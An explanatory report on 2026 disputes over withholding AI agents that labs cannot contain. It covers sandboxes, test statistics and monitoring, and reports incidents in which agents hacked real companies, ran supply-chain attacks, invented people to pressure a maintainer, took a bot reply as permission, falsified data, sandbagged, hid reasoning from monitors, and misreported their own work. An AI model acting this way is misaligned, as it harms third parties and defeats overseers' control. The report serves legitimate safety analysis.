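# Whether AI labs should withhold agents they cannot reliably contain

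## The dispute over releasing AI agents and the terms it uses

In 2026, AI systems being tested at several companies broke out of their test environments and accessed other organisations' computers without permission. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But the incidents started an argument among the companies, their employees and American politicians over who should decide whether such a system goes on sale, and whether a company will hold one back when that costs it money.

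Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, spoke on 15 September at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. He told the audience, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). In the remarks that Business Today printed, he also said that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. If its AI development seems to be getting out of control, he said, it should pause, fix the problem and continue.

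Earlier in the same keynote, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared his industry to carmakers, saying that when a rival has trouble with its brakes, a company should look at its own record. Three days before the keynote, he had asked the whole industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November, he asked for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

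Neither man thinks a company should sell a system it cannot control. They differ over what it takes to make companies act on that.

### Models, agents and frontier labs

A model is the part of an AI product that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It is a large set of numbers tuned on text and other data. ChatGPT, for example, is built on models. When it answers a question, a model produces the words and a person decides what to do with them.

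An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer), to carry out a task over many steps. If a user asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon, a chatbot suggests an airline, while an agent can open the booking sites, compare the fares and buy the ticket. Because an agent can act without a person approving each step, it can also take harmful actions that no person chose.

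Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People call them labs out of habit, though all three sell products. Nvidia is involved in the dispute mainly as their supplier.

### The stages at which a model can do harm

A model can cause damage long before customers use it. Labs train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks by trial and error and earns a reward for success. Business Standard notes that a model can learn to bypass a safety restriction if doing so increases its reward. If the training computers are also not fully isolated, the agent can act outside them. According to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because an internal research model had got past its network isolation (*Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型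 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出*, 2026).

Testing carries a similar risk, because testers give a model hard tasks to find out what it can do, including things nobody would want it to do outside a test. In the best-known incident of the year, which OpenAI disclosed in July, an agent built on the company's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for open-source AI. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the agent was undergoing an internal evaluation of its hacking skills and ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

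Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the model is released to the public. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company. An agent used this way works on the lab's systems and may help build its successor. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, as quoted in the International Business Times UK article *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

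In a limited release, a lab gives a model only to selected customers or offers a version with some capabilities blocked. According to unwire.hk, people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed releasing their strongest models only for certain uses, such as business work and scientific research. In a general release, a lab makes a model available to the public or to any paying customer. With more users, an agent has more chances to go wrong, and some users will want to misuse it.

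OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups these stages into three, each with its own protections. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale once outsiders have access.

Withholding can mean delaying, restricting or cancelling the release or use of a model at any of these stages. Taken literally, Huang's advice not to release covers only the last two, but he later spoke about the earlier ones as well. In an interview with the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein, published on 23 September, he said that if labs have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Dina 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

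### Containment, alignment and authorised scope

Containment means technical limits that stop an agent from affecting anything outside a set boundary, whatever it tries to do. A locked medicine cabinet similarly keeps tablets out of a toddler's reach, no matter how much the child wants them.

Labs usually contain an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which they train or test it. To learn whether a model can break into a computer, testers have to let it try, so the target should be a dummy computer. Sandboxes are also useful in training, because an agent that learns by trial and error will make errors, and inside a sandbox they should harm nobody. OpenAI now requires the environments in which it trains frontier models to be separate from the internet, according to unwire.hk.

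Alignment is the degree to which a model tries to do what its developers and users intend, including staying within limits, even unstated ones. For example, a good babysitter who is asked to have the children asleep by eight knows not to give them cough syrup, even though the parents didn't mention it.

Huang also separates containment from alignment. He told Klein that the Hugging Face breach revealed problems with both, and described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. Alignment usually also means that the software keeps to those limits. An agent can break a clear instruction, so a lab has to find out whether the agent will keep to the limits as well as whether anyone stated them.

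Authorised scope is the set of systems an agent has permission to use and actions it has permission to take for a task. Similarly, a plumber who comes to mend a kitchen tap may turn off the water and empty the cupboard under the sink, but may not go through the desk upstairs, even if the guarantee for the tap is in it.

An agent can overstep in the same way while doing the job its user set. OpenAI found this in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model would proceed without asking the user's permission and sometimes try to use outside tools even where that might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. OpenAI cancelled the release, as Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

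A lab can rely on a sound sandbox to stop a badly aligned agent from doing harm outside it, or on good alignment to keep an agent within its authorised scope even if the sandbox leaks. Release requires removing much of the sandbox, because customers want an agent that can access their real email, files and accounts. Safety then depends far more on alignment, the permissions the customer sets and any monitoring the lab continues.

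### From July to December 2026

- 21 July: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes his first essay and commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises the same.
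- 15 September: Huang tells Dreamforce that the industry needs no new laws.
- 20 September to 1 October: OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reports that it has scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- By 16 October: President Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force has started work and told labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Six chief executives had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September.
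- 24 November: Axios reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI fear their unreleased models are too dangerous to release.
- 30 November: Amodei asks for legislation, and OpenAI's leaders call for shared safety standards.
- 3 and 4 December: The White House announces deadlines under the accord, and the newsletter Transformer counts three serious federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models.

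### The parties and their interests

Huang holds that companies should withhold products they do not trust, and that the market and existing liability law are enough to make them do so. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, has similarly said that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind.

Nvidia has a large financial interest in the pace of AI because labs train and run their models on its chips. More caution could hurt its sales, but could also offset some of that loss, because Huang expects that the computing power labs use for evaluation could grow tenfold.

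Nvidia's sales depend on the White House too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Huang. Nvidia says it has since halted those shipments.

Amodei wants the law to require tests, outside evaluators and limits on speed at every frontier lab, though he rejects a full pause. He warned in November that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

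Amodei's company, Anthropic, went public on the Nasdaq that same month. Before the listing, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to a Bulgarian report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Anthropic has delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Rivals that do not wait gain that time on Anthropic, whereas a law would slow every company. Amodei acknowledges that his advocacy has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an established company gets rules written in its favour. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

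In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders, Altman and company president Greg Brockman, call for shared standards requiring a lab to show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each new level of capability. According to The Free Press Journal's summary in *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the essay also says that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

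OpenAI also needs to regain trust after the Hugging Face breach. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September.

The worried employees say competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone, and more than 1,300 lab workers signed a letter to that effect. In a later Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, some insiders went further and argued for an end to new training. Employees also told Axios they feared their leaders would put profit before safety. The report does not name these employees, who earn their living from the models that worry them. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants the public to hear from them directly.

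The White House prefers what Trump calls "self-policing", under the voluntary accord that Huang, Amodei, Altman and three other chief executives signed. The companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The administration may already go further than "voluntary" suggests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

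Trump regards AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But in a September poll that the report cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

The legislators who want binding rules would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Most of the bills' sponsors are Democrats. The Republicans include Moran, who co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, and Representative Celeste Maloy, one of three House members behind the SAFE AI Act.

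The issue has become a matter of electoral credit for Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Democrats will control the agenda in both chambers from January, but the president, who has dismissed calls for regulation, will still be in office.

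## What reliable containment means and what a test can show

When a lab "cannot contain" an agent, the agent may be able to break out of the sandbox where the lab trains and tests it, or it may go beyond its authorised scope once customers have connected it to the internet. A stronger sandbox helps only with the first problem.

### Sandboxes that hold and agents that stay in scope

A sound sandbox can keep a capable agent from doing harm. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published the results of a hacking exercise called Zero Energy. AISI had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and it told OpenAI's models to take control of the part used for research. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded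 in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. AISI disabled internet access throughout, so the attacks harmed nobody. But AISI had ordered the attacks, so the exercise doesn't show whether either model would attack a network without being asked.

An obedient agent in a leaky sandbox is the opposite case. Anthropic had something close to it in four incidents during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent that follows such instructions exactly can still break into a real company, because it has been misinformed about where it is. It might notice that the company is real and stop, but a lab that counts on this is relying on the agent's judgement to make up for a fault in the sandbox.

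The hardest case to judge is an agent that crosses limits only under adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. What the failure shows depends on how the testers provoked it. If they had to order the model to misbehave, the result mainly concerns misuse, since a malicious customer could give the same order. If they only gave it a very hard task and left a forbidden shortcut within reach, many ordinary customers will do the same by accident. The lab can't dismiss either failure as artificial. It has to estimate how often the test conditions will come up in use, because with enough customers even rare conditions come up every day.

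### What a test measures and how a lab uses the result

Some tests measure capability. Testers tell an agent to break out of a sandbox or into a network, and count how often it succeeds. They usually turn off the lab's safeguards to find out the most the model can do. In March, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks for safely testing whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

Other tests measure tendency by giving the agent a legitimate task, an obstacle, and a way round the obstacle that it should not take. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with that model on 3 September, describes several. One used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target computer. OpenAI hid a second copy of the text in a nearby service that was easier to attack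 but was not part of the target. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden service in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3% of the time.

In another OpenAI test, agents doing office work met a warning or were refused access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards that customers' agents have. Still, even Astra's lower rate means that it does not reliably stop when it meets a warning or refusal.

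An agent that stays inside a sandbox during a test may be unable to leave or may not have tried. If it was unable, the result may not hold for the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and its successor succeeded in every completed attempt. If the agent did not try, the sandbox has not been tested. AISI advises evaluators that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries" (AISI's *Incident Report* (2026)).

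A capability result affects a release decision by determining which safeguards a lab must have in place. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Further tests later showed that it had. OpenAI then required safeguards, both during development and before release, against severe harm from attackers using the model and from the model acting without authorisation.

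OpenAI used the results on tendency differently. It wrote that it was confident in releasing Astra, despite finding the model harder to monitor, because its tests showed Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. This comparison with an older product supports replacing Sol with Astra, but it does not show whether either model is reliable enough to sell. Judging that requires knowing how often the agent fails.

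### How many clean runs make an agent reliable

Suppose an agent breaks its limits in a share *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failure want to know how high *p* could still be. By convention they take the value at which a clean streak of that length would have had only a 5% chance, so they solve

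(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 runs cannot show that.

For a product, 1% is a lot. The table assumes that customers give the agent a million tasks a day.

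| Clean runs, with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound still permits |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A bound of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. A single failure among them raises the bound to roughly 1 in 63,000, and the testers would then need about 474,000 runs in total, with no further failures, to establish the 1 in 100,000 bound.

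Cost alone would probably not stop a large lab from doing 300,000 runs. A median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so 300,000 would cost about $50 million. The lab could also have a model read the results, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts to search for further incidents.

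Independence is harder to achieve. Testers who repeat one task 300,000 times learn little about how the agent handles other tasks. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so a kind of request that makes one copy go wrong may do the same to every copy that receives it, perhaps thousands on the same afternoon. The formula requires 300,000 tasks drawn from the same mixture that customers will bring, and nobody knows that mixture exactly before release.

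OpenAI has come closest to such a sample with a simulation based on its own employees' work. It took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra redo that step while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's actions at severity 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 73 for Sol. A severity 3 action is one that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. In one case, a user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

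Thirty-four in 54,218 is 0.063%, or about 630 such actions a day at a million tasks a day. The monitor flagged nothing at severity 4, which is reserved for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate at that severity could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, or 55 a day at the same volume. OpenAI cautions that the results describe work inside the company better than its customers' use. A failure rate also needs a severity attached, because 630 overly intrusive debugging sessions are a very different problem from 630 break-ins.

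### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes what began as a routine test. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new simulated network for hacking exercises with an existing one. It gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and turned off the filters that the models' makers normally use to block dangerous hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving one of the test machines through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

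AISI found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because individuals were vigilant.

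AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. The agents did not try to break out of their virtual machines or attack the institute's own systems, and they reached the internet through a connection AISI had deliberately left open. The sandbox did what it was built to do, but the agents still went far outside their authorised scope. A report that said only that containment held, or only that it failed, would have misled readers.

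Ten in 122 is 8.2%, but with so few runs the underlying rate is uncertain, and a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) extends from about 4.5% to 14.4%. That interval also assumes independent runs of a single system. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, together with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The models also differed greatly. Since one GPT-5.6 Sol run accounts for both of that model's actions, the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's, out of 43, or 21%. Sol's one run was out of 35, or 3%. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs, but with only about nine runs each, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 28%.

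These percentages are not rates for products on sale. AISI tested the models with their filters off, a configuration the public cannot buy. The task was a difficult hacking challenge, which already requires an agent to break into systems, and few customers ask for that. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. No one had told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone, because AISI had assumed that models with alignment training did not need that instruction.

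These conditions explain only some of the behaviour. AISI reports that some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The study shows that current agents can keep deceiving real people for the sake of a task without anyone prompting them to deceive. It was not designed to measure how often customers' agents would do so.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

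For its next study, AISI recreated the July situation without the live internet. The agent in July had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI gave the model simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models produced all the responses the model received, so the websites, developers and software it attacked were imaginary.

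Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off OpenAI's filters for this activity. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop it, so these are again not the rates a customer would see.

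Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as permission, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who checked only whether the agents asked would have rated Astra the most careful of the three.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks in an earlier set of results from the same evaluation, which OpenAI published in the system card. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The drop supports Huang's description of alignment as telling software which routes are off limits, but the two remaining attacks count against it because the model crossed stated limits. Two attacks in 500 runs are also compatible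 with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.4%.

The 12% in the card and the later 29.2% concern the same model and the same kind of attack. The difference might come from the prompts, the version of the model or what AISI counted as a completed attack. A reader who saw only one of the figures would have formed a quite different impression of Astra depending on which one it was.

The results also differ from OpenAI's own. In the ExploitGym test Astra never touched the forbidden service while Sol attacked it in more than half the runs, but in AISI's test Astra behaved much worse than Sol. This may be partly because a supply-chain attack takes skill, so a more capable model will complete more of them even if it is no more inclined to try. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it lacked that skill. But Astra's perfect record in one hacking exercise did not carry over to another that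 offered a similar opportunity to exceed its limits. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to say that seeing no failures in its own tests does not establish that the model will respect its limits elsewhere.

### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as in use. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. If it keeps to its limits because it has noticed the test, a clean run is weak evidence of how it acts when it does not think it is being tested.

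Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra for OpenAI over three days. In one task, set in a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

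Suppose half of all test runs are worthless because the model recognises that it is being tested. Then 300,000 clean runs count as 150,000, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. A lab could accept that. But this awareness is counted only when the model writes it down. If the model recognises most tests without writing so, the number of useful runs could be close to zero without anyone knowing.

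Agents can also work out a lot about their surroundings. In April, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can weaken the evidence from bad results as well as good ones. In the supply-chain study, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of what it would do to a real project. AISI names this as the study's main limitation. It adds that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated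 before acting against them. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a test could therefore still do harm if it can hold that belief by mistake.

### Reasoning that monitors can no longer rely on

Labs try to infer an agent's intentions from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. An automated monitor searches this text for signs that the agent intends to break a rule or mislead the user. This can help distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate violations, which may look the same from the agent's actions alone.

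OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that reading a model's written reasoning has become a less dependable way to check its behaviour. Astra controls what appears in its chain of thought better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately underperformed in tests. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra otherwise violated fewer restrictions than its predecessor. Even so, a company that relies on written reasoning to check whether a model's good behaviour is sincere is less able to do so with Astra.

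The loss also weakens the statistical evidence from clean runs, because a run counts as clean when nobody detected a violation. If a monitor catches only half of violations, 300 clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of 2%, and if it catches one in ten, with a rate of about 10%. In July, AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating, meaning actions outside the scope of a test, had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their chain of thought often contained no reasoning about it.

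How much this matters depends on the harm. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. Deleting a database, for example, looks bad whatever the model was thinking. Subtler conduct is harder to catch, such as poor work on safety research that could be sabotage or an honest failure.

Some outside researchers worry more about the next models than about Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that several were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers. They fear other companies will copy and extend the design until people cannot read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over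 its chain of thought, and is still looking for the cause. It also concedes that if later models decline in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many forms of misbehaviour.

### Differences between the test and the customer

A test can be easier or harder for an agent than real use, and it is often both in different ways. Zero Energy shows that many of the differences are mundane. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, its simulated company had no security staff to respond to an attack, and one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router fault also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. All this made the task easier than a real break-in. But AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results, and a real attacker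 might have all three.

For an agent that oversteps without an attacker behind it, the differences between tests and real use that matter most are how long the agent runs and what it is connected to. Tests are short, while customers may leave an agent running for days, connected to many systems and to other agents. OpenAI has begun to test whether agents contact one another without permission, but it acknowledges that its published measurements leave out contact between agents working for the same user in the same coding session, a kind of contact it had noticed in internal tests.

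Earlier in the year, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before its model Mythos Preview could work widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use. The company worried most about long tasks on connected systems, which were hard to test properly in a day. The institute still considers tests before release necessary, but argues that control should centre on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

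### What realistic tests, outside testers and monitoring add

In response to much of this, labs and testers can reasonably say that they can make tests more like real use, let other people run them, and keep watching agents after release.

Simulated tests have become more realistic. To check its Codex simulation, OpenAI showed another model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, so OpenAI repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol using only tasks in which neither model had shown such awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness expressed in the models' reasoning explains the improvement,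 but it doesn't rule out awareness they didn't express.

Outside testers bring different ideas of what might go wrong. AISI based its supply-chain test on recent real incidents and found a weakness that OpenAI's ExploitGym test had not revealed. Huang supports outside auditors, and told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, while most labs put the same share into capability. But outside testers need time and access, and Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. A test based on past incidents is also designed to find known kinds of failure, and AISI calls detecting new kinds an urgent and open technical question.

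Monitoring changes the arithmetic more than any other measure. Suppose a lab wants fewer than 1 harmful failure in 100,000 tasks. Without monitoring, it needs 300,000 clean runs. With a monitor that stops an action before it does damage, the lab could instead show that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, which takes 3,000 clean runs, and that the monitor misses fewer than 1 violation in 100, which takes 300 planted violations caught without a miss. Multiplied together, the two rates come to 1 in 100,000, for 3,300 tests instead of 300,000. (Confidence drops a little, because both bounds have to hold at once.)

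The multiplication works only if the monitor is as good at catching the agent's real violations as it is at catching planted ones. It may be worse at catching real ones, because testers who overlook a kind of misbehaviour will neither test for it nor plant examples of it, and an agent that hides its reasoning may evade both the test and the monitor. OpenAI describes the model's own alignment as the main protection, for which "there is no substitute", and monitoring as an additional layer. It has extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use by customers, which takes significant computing power.

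Monitored use also provides the evidence that tests lack. If a lab released an agent to a few customers who together gave it 10,000 tasks a day, it would have 300,000 real tasks after a month. These would reflect what those customers want and give the model far fewer signs that it was being tested. If the monitor found no violations, the lab would have its bound of 1 in 100,000 for that group of customers, provided the monitor had missed none.

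But those customers, and anyone their agents reach, would bear the risk in the meantime. This may be acceptable where a lab can stop and reverse the damage, but much less acceptable where an agent could do lasting harm before anyone looks. AISI's staff ended the July runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had already been acting against real people and organisations for three days, since 25 July. AISI has since begun adding monitors that watch a test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope.

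## How agents reached real systems without permission in 2026

Between April and September 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accessed computers that the companies had not meant them to access. Each time, a lab or its contractor was training or testing the agent.

Three things went wrong, often together. Some testers misconfigured the sandbox, which gave agents unintended access to the internet. Some agents recognised that they had gone beyond what they were authorised to do and carried on. Monitoring was often late, because either nobody saw what the agent was doing or the people who saw it did not stop the run.

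### Hacking tests with an open internet connection

Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, runs hacking tests for several frontier labs. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Everything in the exercise should be imaginary, but in spring 2026 some of Irregular's tests were mistakenly connected to the internet.

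In May, Google's Gemini took a test involving a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. While searching the web for the name, Gemini also found login details belonging to other companies and used them to enter two more protected systems. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly retrieved no information from any of them.

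Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had believed the three websites were within the scope of the test. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google does not class the behaviour as misalignment, because Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases. Google also saw no need to announce the breaches, because it judged that its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google "kept it quiet for months".

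Gemini stopped, which counts in its favour, but only after it had broken in. Its stopping doesn't show that the safety checks worked, because the sandbox had failed to keep Gemini off the internet.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review found six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. All six took place in tests built with Irregular.

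Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, carried out four of the runs, all against one company that had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data, the most serious harm Anthropic identified. In every run the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

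Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry where programmers download code. The software was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details taken from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

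The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the application as real and unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). This fits the research model's run, since false instructions explain most of what it did. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because being falsely told that there was no internet access does not explain why the model continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5's conduct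 fell short of what the company wants, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

ETV Bharat contrasts Gemini with Claude, reporting that Claude did not stop after realising the companies were real. This is true of Opus 4.7, but the research model did stop. Anthropic judged that the research model had still gone too far before stopping, a stricter standard than Google applied to Gemini.

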